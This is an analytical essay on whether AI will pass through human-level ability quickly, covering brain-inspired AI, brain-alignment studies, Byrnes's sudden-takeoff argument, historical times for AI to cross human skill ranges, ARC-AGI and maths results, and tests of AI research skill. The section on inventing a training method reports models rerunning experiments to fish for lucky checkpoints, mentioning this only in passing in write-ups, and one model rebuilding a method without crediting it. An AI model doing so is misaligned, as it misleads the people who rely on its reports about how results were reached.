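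Brains also keep learning, and a person can learn a new colleague's name without forgetting the names they already know. A language model's weights normally stay fixed until its developer trains it again, and new training can erase old skills. Shankar and colleagues list lifelong learning without such forgetting among the main unsolved problems.

For these reasons, some researchers are pursuing new designs. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes the approach of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. His design, called JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. It is only loosely inspired by the brain and is clearly not a model of the cortex.

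### Aeroplanes and birds

People who doubt that AI needs neuroscience often point out that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. Inventors who built flapping machines failed, and the Wright brothers succeeded after measuring lift in a wind tunnel. The Wrights did borrow a principle from birds, without copying details such as feathers. They steered by twisting the aeroplane's wings, partly because they had watched birds twist their wingtips.

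The comparison with flight is imperfect because the Wright brothers could measure lift and drag before they had a working aircraft. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what intelligence requires, so they can't easily tell which features of the brain, like a bird's feathers, they can leave out.

Zador raised another objection in 2019. A plane flies faster and higher than a bird and carries more cargo, but it can't dive into the water to catch a fish. He argued that people who ask for general AI want a machine that matches human abilities so closely that it would have to be built rather like a brain.

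That is a reason to think engineered AI will have trouble matching people at everything, but not that it will stay below them at most things. Within ten years of the Wrights' first flight, aeroplanes were faster than any bird in level flight, yet they still can't land on a twig. If AI develops as aircraft did, its abilities will be very uneven, and by the time it matches people at the skills that are hardest to engineer, it will be far beyond them at others.

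### Do more brain-like models perform better?

Researchers measure how brain-like a network is by giving it the same pictures or text as a person or monkey. They fit a simple formula that predicts the brain's activity from the network's, then test the formula on new pictures or text. The better the predictions, the higher the network's *brain alignment*.

For several years, networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the activity of cells in the visual cortex. Linsley and colleagues found that this trend reversed once networks passed about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming objects in photographs. At that point, networks explained about half of the variation in cell activity on a public benchmark of recordings from monkeys' visual cortex, and more accurate networks have explained less. Linsley and colleagues also tested several hundred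 networks themselves. Of these, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate, but one of the four, released in 2023, predicted the monkeys' cell activity no better than a network from 2019.

To find out why, they asked volunteers to mark the parts of each picture that helped them recognise the object. The most accurate networks tended to rely on other parts, including backgrounds and watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the same parts as people, alignment rose again. So engineers can still make a network more brain-like, but improving its accuracy no longer does this by itself. A system that exceeds human accuracy by using different clues will probably also make different mistakes from people, which makes an uneven profile of abilities more likely.

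The evidence from language points partly the other way. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) deliberately made language models less brain-like. They used three small models, the largest with about a billion weights, and brain scans of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio programme. They trained each model to discard information that helped to predict the scans while still predicting text well. A control model had the same training, but with the scans shuffled so that they no longer matched the text. On more than 200 language tests, the less brain-like models did worse overall, especially on grammar and meaning. Models trained to be more brain-like did better.

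The effect was weaker for one of the three models, GPT-2. It is also hard to interpret, because scans of somebody reading contain information about grammar and meaning, so removing whatever predicts the scans probably removes some knowledge of language too. The models may simply need that knowledge, whether or not they store it the way a brain does.

### Whether language models become more brain-like as they grow

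*Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models with between 82 million and 70 billion weights could predict brain activity, recorded through electrodes on the brains of ten epilepsy patients as they listened to a half-hour podcast. Larger models predicted the activity better, but the improvement levelled off at around 7 billion weights, and one model with 66 billion did worse.

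AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, tested each of eight models at 34 points in training. Before training, the models' alignment with the brain was already about half its later level. It rose sharply, peaked after about 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and stayed roughly level for the rest of the 300 billion. Alignment closely followed the models' mastery of grammar, while their reasoning and knowledge of the world kept improving after alignment had levelled off.

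The two studies disagree about the effect of model size. AlKhamissi and colleagues took the same number of units from every model and found that size no longer reliably predicted alignment, perhaps because a larger model otherwise gives the formula more numbers. Hong and colleagues also ran a test in which every model gave the formula equally many numbers, and larger models still did better, although all the predictions were poorer. Both studies found that alignment eventually stops rising. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked mainly at the brain's language areas, so models could still come to resemble other areas as they learn to reason.

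*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) argues that even a high alignment score is not enough to show that a network works the way a brain does, and that larger networks could get better at predicting neural activity while their methods diverge from the brain's. In October 2026, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki reported a more specific mismatch in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*. Thirty people read 108 sentences that separated word meaning from sentence structure. The models poorly captured how word order changes the brain's representation of a sentence's meaning.

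### Learning from a child's share of words

According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children need fewer than 100 million words to acquire language, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The BabyLM Challenge is a contest to train the best model on limited text, with separate categories for 100 million and 10 million words. The aim is to stay close to what a person might encounter by age 13, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025).

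The first contest drew more than 30 entries. On its tests, the winners beat models that had trained on trillions of words. So at least some of the gap existed because text was plentiful and developers had little reason to use less of it. Imitating childhood more closely has been less useful. Many entrants have tried giving their models easy text before hard text, with little benefit. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that some new methods brought real gains without simply using more computing. But these contests mostly test grammar and fairly simple understanding, and a 13-year-old can do much more.

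*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that it is unfair to compare how much data people and AI models need to learn, because people don't start from nothing. It cites Dubey and colleagues (2018), who altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders, keys and monsters. People normally finished the game in under two minutes, but took more than twenty minutes without those clues. Children also learn from sight, and the essay estimates that by the age of 12 the eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a leading model's training text contains. The brain also has around 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured number of weights in one of the largest models of 2026, and larger networks need less data to reach a given level of performance.

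Some of these arguments are weaker than others. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that people born deaf and blind are about as intelligent as anyone else, so the volume of images can't matter much. Counting a synapse as one weight is also little more than a convention. These arguments bear on whether AI is missing an important learning method. If experience and size explain the gap, developers can close it gradually with larger models and more computing. Otherwise, somebody may find the missing method, and AI could improve a great deal at once.

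### Neuromorphic AI as a by-product of emulation

Emulation researchers might find such a method by accident. To make a copied brain work, they have to learn how its cells and synapses behave, and some of that knowledge could improve an artificial network long before anyone can scan a whole human brain. This is why Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a push for emulation may produce neuromorphic AI first. He considered that a bad result because the machinery would be unfamiliar and wouldn't offer the reassurance of copying a particular person.

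Much of the brain's activity takes place inside cells, on a scale of nanometres. In *The technological landscape affecting artificial general intelligence and the importance of nanoscale neural probes* (2017), Daniel Eth argues that brain emulation is unlikely without probes small enough to record this activity, so better probes would favour emulation over neuromorphic AI.

Emulation research has so far produced connectomes and simulated flies, but none of the methods behind the leading AI systems. A brain-inspired network that borrowed only the brain's learning method, unlike a faithful copy of a person, could be any size, and it would have no particular reason to stop at human-level ability.

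### Byrnes's argument for a sudden brain-like AI

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) says he does not believe language models will ever reach AGI. His test is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. He says people can do this because they have a learning method that nobody has discovered yet. The cortex consists of a similar circuit repeated about 100 million times, and its design has to fit into a fairly small genome. Humans invented farming and computers without any change to that design. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it.

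Byrnes expects brain-like AI to advance suddenly because it would have to work everything out for itself, so it would look unimpressive until nearly all its parts were in place. He thinks language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but limits them to roughly what people already know. If a brain-like AI could work its way up to human understanding, it could go past it with a little more training. Byrnes guesses that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and no more than about two years.

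He also expects training to take a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten data-centre chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 23 days at full speed, which is close to his guess of a couple of weeks.

Byrnes's argument resembles Bostrom's scenario of a missing insight, but it proposes what the insight might be and doesn't require recursive self-improvement. It mainly supports the view that AI could pass through human level quickly. Byrnes expects that superintelligence may arrive before anyone has put the new kind of AI to use. At the extreme, he thinks one training run could go from irrelevance to superintelligence. Finished systems would then skip human level, although some copies saved during training would probably be at that level.

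### Replies, and the evidence of 2026

A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that a weak version of the new method would come first, and that developers would combine it with language models and run it on enormous computers while it was still inefficient. Language models also have a simple core that one could explain in about 30 pages, but getting good results from it still took years of work. The commenter estimates that a game-playing program like DeepMind's AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more computing to go from skilled to strongly superhuman.

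How much that matters depends on how efficient the new method is at first. If Byrnes's estimate of the computation needed is right, 300 times that amount would be 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than GPT-4 used, and a large company could manage it almost immediately. If early versions are a thousand times less efficient than the brain, as the reply suggests, developers would have to close that gap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes three estimates that language models become about three or four times more efficient each year. At three times a year, a thousandfold improvement takes a little over six years. Byrnes answers that those gains come from features of language models that a brain-like AI wouldn't share. He also asks what would hold the new method back, given that anyone who got stuck could consult 100,000 neuroscience papers.

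In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts that AGI may need a new method but doubts that this would interrupt the trend of AI progress. If language models stalled, he expects companies would try the alternatives they already have and continue from the same point. He gives a 25% chance that an advance as important as the transformer or deep learning will arrive within three to five years. He also notes that companies already have the computing power. This hardware overhang would shorten any delay, but it would also help a new method that needs little computing power to grow very quickly.

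Byrnes's forecast is hard to test in advance, because he predicts that brain-like AI will look unimpressive until shortly before the end. His view of language models is easier to check. In 2025 he used the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, as an example of something that could stay unsolved for a long time despite a large prize. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's language model, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first but says, in a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The next day, the community around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof,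 certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof counts against the idea that language models can't get far beyond what people already know, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Founding a company without help is a different kind of test, and has no such check. The proof also doesn't refute Byrnes's point that important ideas can go undiscovered for decades.

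The better language models get before a brain-like AI suddenly appears, the less its arrival would count as skipping human-level AI. If language models are already doing most human work by then, AI as a whole will have spent years in the human range, even if the new kind of AI goes straight from useless to superhuman.

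## How long AI has taken to cross the range of human skill

On some tasks, AI has already crossed the range of human skill, from beginner to better than the best living person. The time this took is the most direct evidence about whether AI could pass through human level so quickly that people would hardly use it at that level. The older crossings mostly took decades. Several recent ones took a few years or even months, but part of the difference comes from the kinds of tests researchers now use.

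### Counting the years

AI Impacts has collected many of the dates. For each task, its researchers define beginner and champion levels of skill, find the first AI to reach each level, and count the years in between.

Chess is the easiest task to measure because players have Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. A beginner has a rating of about 800, an average player 1,500 and a professional 2,200. Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2,882 in 2014. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first beginner-level program to 1957 and the first program above any human rating to 2006, when Rybka reached 2,902. Crossing the human range therefore took 49 years. Grace's earlier estimate of about four decades fits an endpoint of 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program is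 the better player overall.

The 1957 date is uncertain, since it comes from a graph that Moravec published without a source. The choice of starting level affects the estimate more. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses a Swedish rating list that begins in 1984 with a chess computer at 1,631, a little above the average player. By 2005 a program on an ordinary processor had passed the best humans. Going from slightly above average to superhuman on affordable machines therefore took about 21 years.

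A reader of Grace's 2015 article raised a related objection. A grandmaster differs from a beginner in years of practice as well as in talent, so AI's slow crossing in chess may mostly show how much practice helps. The dates don't rule out that the human range of general intelligence is narrow and that AI could cross it quickly. But employers usually hire trained people, so an AI that replaces them has to match their training too.

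The endpoints for other games are less certain than those for chess:

- **Draughts.** AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* starts with a program that Arthur Samuel showed on television in 1956. It ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. Chinook never beat Tinsley.
- **Go.** Early programs rarely played in tournaments, so they had no ratings. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, could only establish that programs were better than beginners by 1987. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017, and a new version that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100.
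- **StarCraft.** For this video game, Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, relied on private conversations with programmers for the starting date. At the other end, DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who seems to have ranked 13th in that year's championship series. That is a high level but not clearly a superhuman one, and it depends partly on how fast AlphaStar may issue commands.

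| Task | AI at beginner's level | AI at or near the best human level | Years between | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | AI Impacts |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | AI Impacts |
| Go | 1987 or earlier | 2017 | At least 30 | Grace |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 | Korzekwa |
| Backgammon | No date given | No date given | About 20 | Grace |

AI crossed the human range much faster in image classification. In the ImageNet contest, programs get five guesses at what a photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) reports that five untrained people had error rates between 11% and 26%, with a median of 19%. A person who had practised on hundreds of images had an error rate of 5.1%. AlexNet was the first program to beat the untrained median, with 15.3% in 2012, and another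 program had reached 4.5% by 2015. So AI took more than 14 years to reach the untrained human level, then three years to reach the trained level.

This range is probably narrower than the one in chess. Hardly anyone competes at naming ImageNet photographs, so nobody knows how well a very talented person could do after years of practice. High scores also didn't carry over fully to real applications, where AIhub (2024) reported that people still outperformed object-recognition models.

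AI can take a long time to cross even a small part of the human range. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, looked at programs that detect this eye disease in photographs. The first, in 1996, found 88% of cases, while the average specialist found 82%. But it correctly cleared only 84% of healthy eyes, while specialists cleared 95%. In late 2016, a Google program roughly matched specialists on both measures. Johnson puts the delay at about ten years, although the two programs are twenty years apart.

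### Research time and training time

These figures all measure research time, the years it took people to develop better programs. Training time, which is how long one program takes to learn, can be far shorter.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, crossed the whole range of human skill at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi within 24 hours. It began with only the rules of a game, made random moves, and improved by playing against itself until it was superhuman. Copies saved during training would have played like beginners at first and like strong amateurs later.

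Measured in research time, though, AlphaZero arrived sixty years after the first chess program to play at beginner level and eleven years after Rybka. It depended on decades of work on search, neural networks and learning by self-play, and on thousands of specialised chips. It was also not far ahead of other chess programs. AI Impacts puts its rating just below 3,500, and a program on the Swedish list had reached 3,529 by 2019.

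AlphaZero shows that training can take a system through human level too quickly for anyone to use the intermediate versions. But people had been using mediocre chess programs for decades, so chess AI as a whole did not skip human level. A similar training run would make general AI skip human level only if every earlier system were still well below it.

AI Impacts also considered whether AlphaZero's ability to learn several games was a sudden advance. It didn't investigate the question, but noted that the answer depends on whether anyone had worked hard on building such a system before. If few people had, rapid success would be weak evidence about progress in fields where thousands of researchers already compete.

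Extra hardware can also make progress look more sudden. Computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* includes data from a November 2014 event where programs ran on two-core laptops. Eleven months later, AlphaGo played a match using 1,202 processors. Some of AlphaGo's advantage came from a large increase in spending on computers, which can happen only occasionally.

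### What a doubling of hardware buys

Doubling a chess program's hardware adds 30 to 60 Elo points, while Grace estimates that doubling the size of a human brain would add roughly 300. She takes the correlation between brain size and intelligence to be about 1/3, so doubling brain size, an increase of seven standard deviations, would raise intelligence by about two standard deviations. One standard deviation in chess skill is about 300 points, so if intelligence accounts for half the variation in skill, the gain is 2 × 300 × ½ = 300 points.

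The step from brain size to intelligence is the weakest. People with larger brains may be slightly more intelligent for other reasons, such as better childhood nutrition, in which case enlarging a brain might raise intelligence much less. Grace also cites an estimate of 300 points from a book on chess talent, but calls it unjustified.

A beginner's rating of 800 is 2,082 points below Carlsen's 2,882. Covering that distance through hardware alone would take 35 to 69 doublings of computing power at 30 to 60 points per doubling, or seven at 300 points. If computing for AI training keeps growing fivefold a year, it doubles about 2.3 times a year, so the crossing would take 15 to 30 years at the chess programs' rate and three years at the brain's.

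Three years is probably too short even if Grace's estimate is right. Brain size corresponds more closely to the size of a network than to the computing used to train it. A larger network usually needs more training data, so doubling a network's size takes more than twice the computing.

Chess programs improved through both faster hardware and better algorithms. If computing power doubled every two years from 1957 to 2006, it would have added roughly 700 to 1,500 rating points, well short of the 2,082 the programs gained. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared versions of the program Stockfish and attributed 30% to 50% of recent progress to computing power and the rest to algorithms. General AI could likewise cross the human range sooner than hardware growth alone would allow, if researchers keep finding better methods.

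### How often technologies jump

AI would need one very large jump to skip human level, and AI Impacts has looked for such jumps in the history of technology. Its earlier survey found about five, and its current survey is much larger.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends and measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, a new invention that takes it to 800 brings 100 years of progress in five years, so it arrived 95 years early. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and about a third of the trends contained at least one such jump.

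Only 1.4% of new data points in the trends AI Impacts studied were jumps of this size, and the rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the group deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. It found no jump of more than ten years in chess ratings between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet didn't count as one either, although the group had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with.

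The causes of the jumps may be more useful than their number. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that chemical explosives took roughly a thousand years to go from about half the power of TNT to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, because they used a different physical process. If intelligence depends on an undiscovered principle, finding it might cause a similar jump.

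The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped for a different reason. Aeroplanes got faster year by year after 1903, but they could not cross the ocean nonstop until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one did so in 1919, it was already about four times as fast as the record-holding ocean liner. The record jumped because one ability, range, had limited the use of another, speed.

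The amount of work that AI can do alone could jump in the same way if one lagging ability has been holding back the others. Such a jump may be predictable. Grace thinks anyone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump that intercontinental missiles caused in 1957.

### Puzzles and competition mathematics

The ARC-AGI tests, started by the AI researcher François Chollet in 2019, measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't seen before. In the first two versions, the solver has to work out a hidden rule from a few examples made of coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal.

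Language models took four years to go from 0% to 5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. At the earlier rate of 1.25 points a year, that gain would have taken about 57 years, so it would count as a jump by AI Impacts' measure. But scores near zero are a poor basis for a trend, because a model can improve considerably before it solves its first puzzle. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the test's public practice problems.

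AI beat the later versions of the ARC-AGI test faster. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, lists later scores in its *Results*.

| Test | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% (all leading models, March 2026) | 99.95% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Under six months |

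Much of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol improved when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model got past the first level on the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with both settings on.

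ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, where it can carry forward only the notes it writes, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned. By November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%. People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, so AI has matched them on the adapted setup but is still some way short on the standard one.

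Systems that needed less computing soon followed. ARC Prize also runs contests in which entries must work offline with limited computing. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best contest score on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 was 24%. A year later it was 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The paper concludes that the top results came from many complementary choices rather than any one component. So even this very rapid rise doesn't seem to have come from one missing insight, although every choice built on a language model that was already powerful.

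On MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions released in 2021, AI went from the level of a doctoral student to that of an olympiad gold medallist in a little over two years. The student, a computer scientist who didn't especially like mathematics, scored 40% on a sample of the problems. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The best language model in 2021 scored about 7%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% in September 2024.

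Progress at the Olympiad itself was also quick. DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard in 2024. In 2025, language models from DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold, each with 35 points out of 42, though some students scored higher.

### What these scores leave out

If people can score 100% on a test, it can show that AI has caught up with them but not how far ahead it is. A system slightly better than people and one that is vastly better would both score 100%.

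ARC-AGI-3 partly avoids this by counting the moves a player makes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This puts it above a typical person who has never seen the game. This comparison doesn't measure Astra against the best human puzzle solver, who would be the champion in AI Impacts' method.

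Leading models tended either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to finish games but waste many moves. A modest improvement in working out the rules then turns many failures into complete successes, so scores can rise very steeply. The underlying ability may be improving more gradually than the score.

The choice of tests also makes crossings look short. Researchers design a new test around what current AI can't do, so scores start near zero even if AI has been getting better at related problems for years. When models solve the test, the designers move on to something harder. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. AI went from failing ARC-AGI-3 to near-perfect scores within months, but researchers have been working on the series for seven years.

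Success on any of these tests may not carry over to general ability. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the claims made for deep learning, accuses people who infer general ability from Astra's successes of the fallacy of composition, assuming that whatever is true of a part is true of the whole.

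An AI model can be strong in one ability and weak in another. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics when it was still failing games that ordinary people can finish. Differences between the two settings explain some of that failure, but a person who could solve the problem wouldn't have needed a change of software to play the games. This is evidence of uneven abilities, though later models improved quickly at the games, which suggests that some weak abilities may not stay weak for long.

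### Whether crossings are getting shorter

The later AI began to cross the range of human skill in a task, the less time it seems to have needed. It took 49 years in chess, at least 30 in Go, about 20 in StarCraft, three in image classification and about two in competition mathematics.

Some of this trend would appear even if crossing times had not changed, because AI Impacts compiled most of its list in 2020 and could include only crossings that were complete or nearly complete. A crossing that began when AI reached beginner level in 1957 could have taken up to 63 years and still made the list. The limit for one that began in 2012 was eight years, so any that will take forty is missing.

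The gap between a beginner and the best person also differs between tasks. Chess has a world championship and players who have trained since childhood, whereas the top of the human range in image classification is set by one person who practised on a few hundred pictures.

Still, the change is probably partly real. Each older game needed its own program, and decades of work on chess contributed little to machine translation. Today one language model can improve at mathematics, puzzles and programming together, and developers can put far more money and computing into it than anyone put into a chess program. Grace doubted in 2015 that a more general method would necessarily progress faster than a specialised one, but general methods can now clearly progress very fast on tasks that a computer can present and score.

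The evidence is weaker for work that takes months, depends on other people or has no agreed measure of success. A better test would compare AI with both ordinary and outstanding people on such work, use the same setup for each model, and allow scores well above the best human's. Chess was the slowest crossing on the list, and it is the best documented because Elo ratings met most of these requirements.

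## How the abilities of present AI systems compare with people's

Of the ways engineering could skip human-level AI, an uneven profile of abilities is the one that can be tested most directly on present systems, because it depends on the gap between a system's best and worst abilities. The leading systems of late 2026 have helped solve a problem that defeated the best mathematicians, but they still do some office work worse than a good employee would.

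### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the function's important zeros lie on a single line. If this is true, it gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes Alpöge as a serious number theorist who came to Anthropic from a junior fellowship at Harvard. Dozens of people compiled the code within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers then used two separate tools to confirm that the code proves the standard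 statement of the hypothesis rather than a similar one. They also ran the proof through several independent checkers written in different programming languages.

These checks establish whether the proof is right, but not how much of it came from Claude. The best evidence for that is Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he had Claude work with him on combining two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting. He then found the corresponding real setting, and from there Claude "began to leave me in awe".

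His example involves an older argument by Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. It counts how many times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over *X* numbers, Claude suggested using √*X* lifts, so a sum over a million numbers would need a thousand. Alpöge expected fellow mathematicians to "fall out of their chairs" at this, and counts tens of such moments. His timeline of the work runs from 6 October to 16 November.

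A person working with Claude did in about six weeks what nobody had done in 167 years. The proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone, because Alpöge chose the direction. But he says many of the most surprising ideas were Claude's, so Claude did more than routine calculation.

In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says people had been naming this problem for decades as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He is answering the suspicion that AI solves whichever famous problems happen to suit it, and that people then judge it by those. He adds that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035. Claude did not foresee it either. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day period, it gave 0.05%.

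### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared how well AI models and people decide which experiments to run in AI research. They wrote eight tasks, on problems such as selecting training data or adapting a trained model to a new use. The person or model being tested only describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs each experiment on a single chip, without being told whether its instructions come from a human. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time.

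The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject before starting. At least two experts tried each task, and the best human attempt set the standard for that task.

The main measure is efficiency. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the best expert's efficiency, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and one by an expert cost $9,123. People still did important work by choosing the problems and writing the programs that score the answers.

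Even within this one skill, the models had weaknesses. The strongest human experts started by measuring how much results vary by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. The models also depended on having a score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the best expert's. However, the experts had been able to see the scores, and four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

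Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final answers by whether they contained new ideas, and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The best models mostly combined known methods. The experts' answers contained no new components either, so the result suggests that skilfully combining known methods is a way to do well on these tasks, and is no evidence that people are more inventive than the models.

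The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a model would take six months to go from half the best expert's efficiency to twice it, quickly crossing at least the upper part of the human range. The quality of the final answers, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of speeding up.

TasteVal starts after someone has chosen which problem to solve. Researchers at Anthropic tested that choice using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. They estimate that experienced researchers agree with the test's preferred proposal 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test measures agreement with experts' opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

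### Inventing a method and finishing a project

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task, in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The researchers compared the gains from the models' methods with those from SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

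GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for time. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing.

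Newer models did better, but under easier conditions, since the SDPO paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so these models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

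The comparison sets a high bar for the models, because SDPO is a published success. Many people who try to invent a training method never produce anything as good, and Epoch AI didn't give the same task to a group of human researchers.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to produce whole research papers. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer each of the central questions from two papers that had not yet been published. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

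The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty machines, although most of the colleagues Kirgis's team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The reviewers found the agents' early ideas reasonable and similar to what they themselves had first tried.

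The problems began when those ideas failed. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When other AI systems repeatedly gave their work negative reviews, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems.

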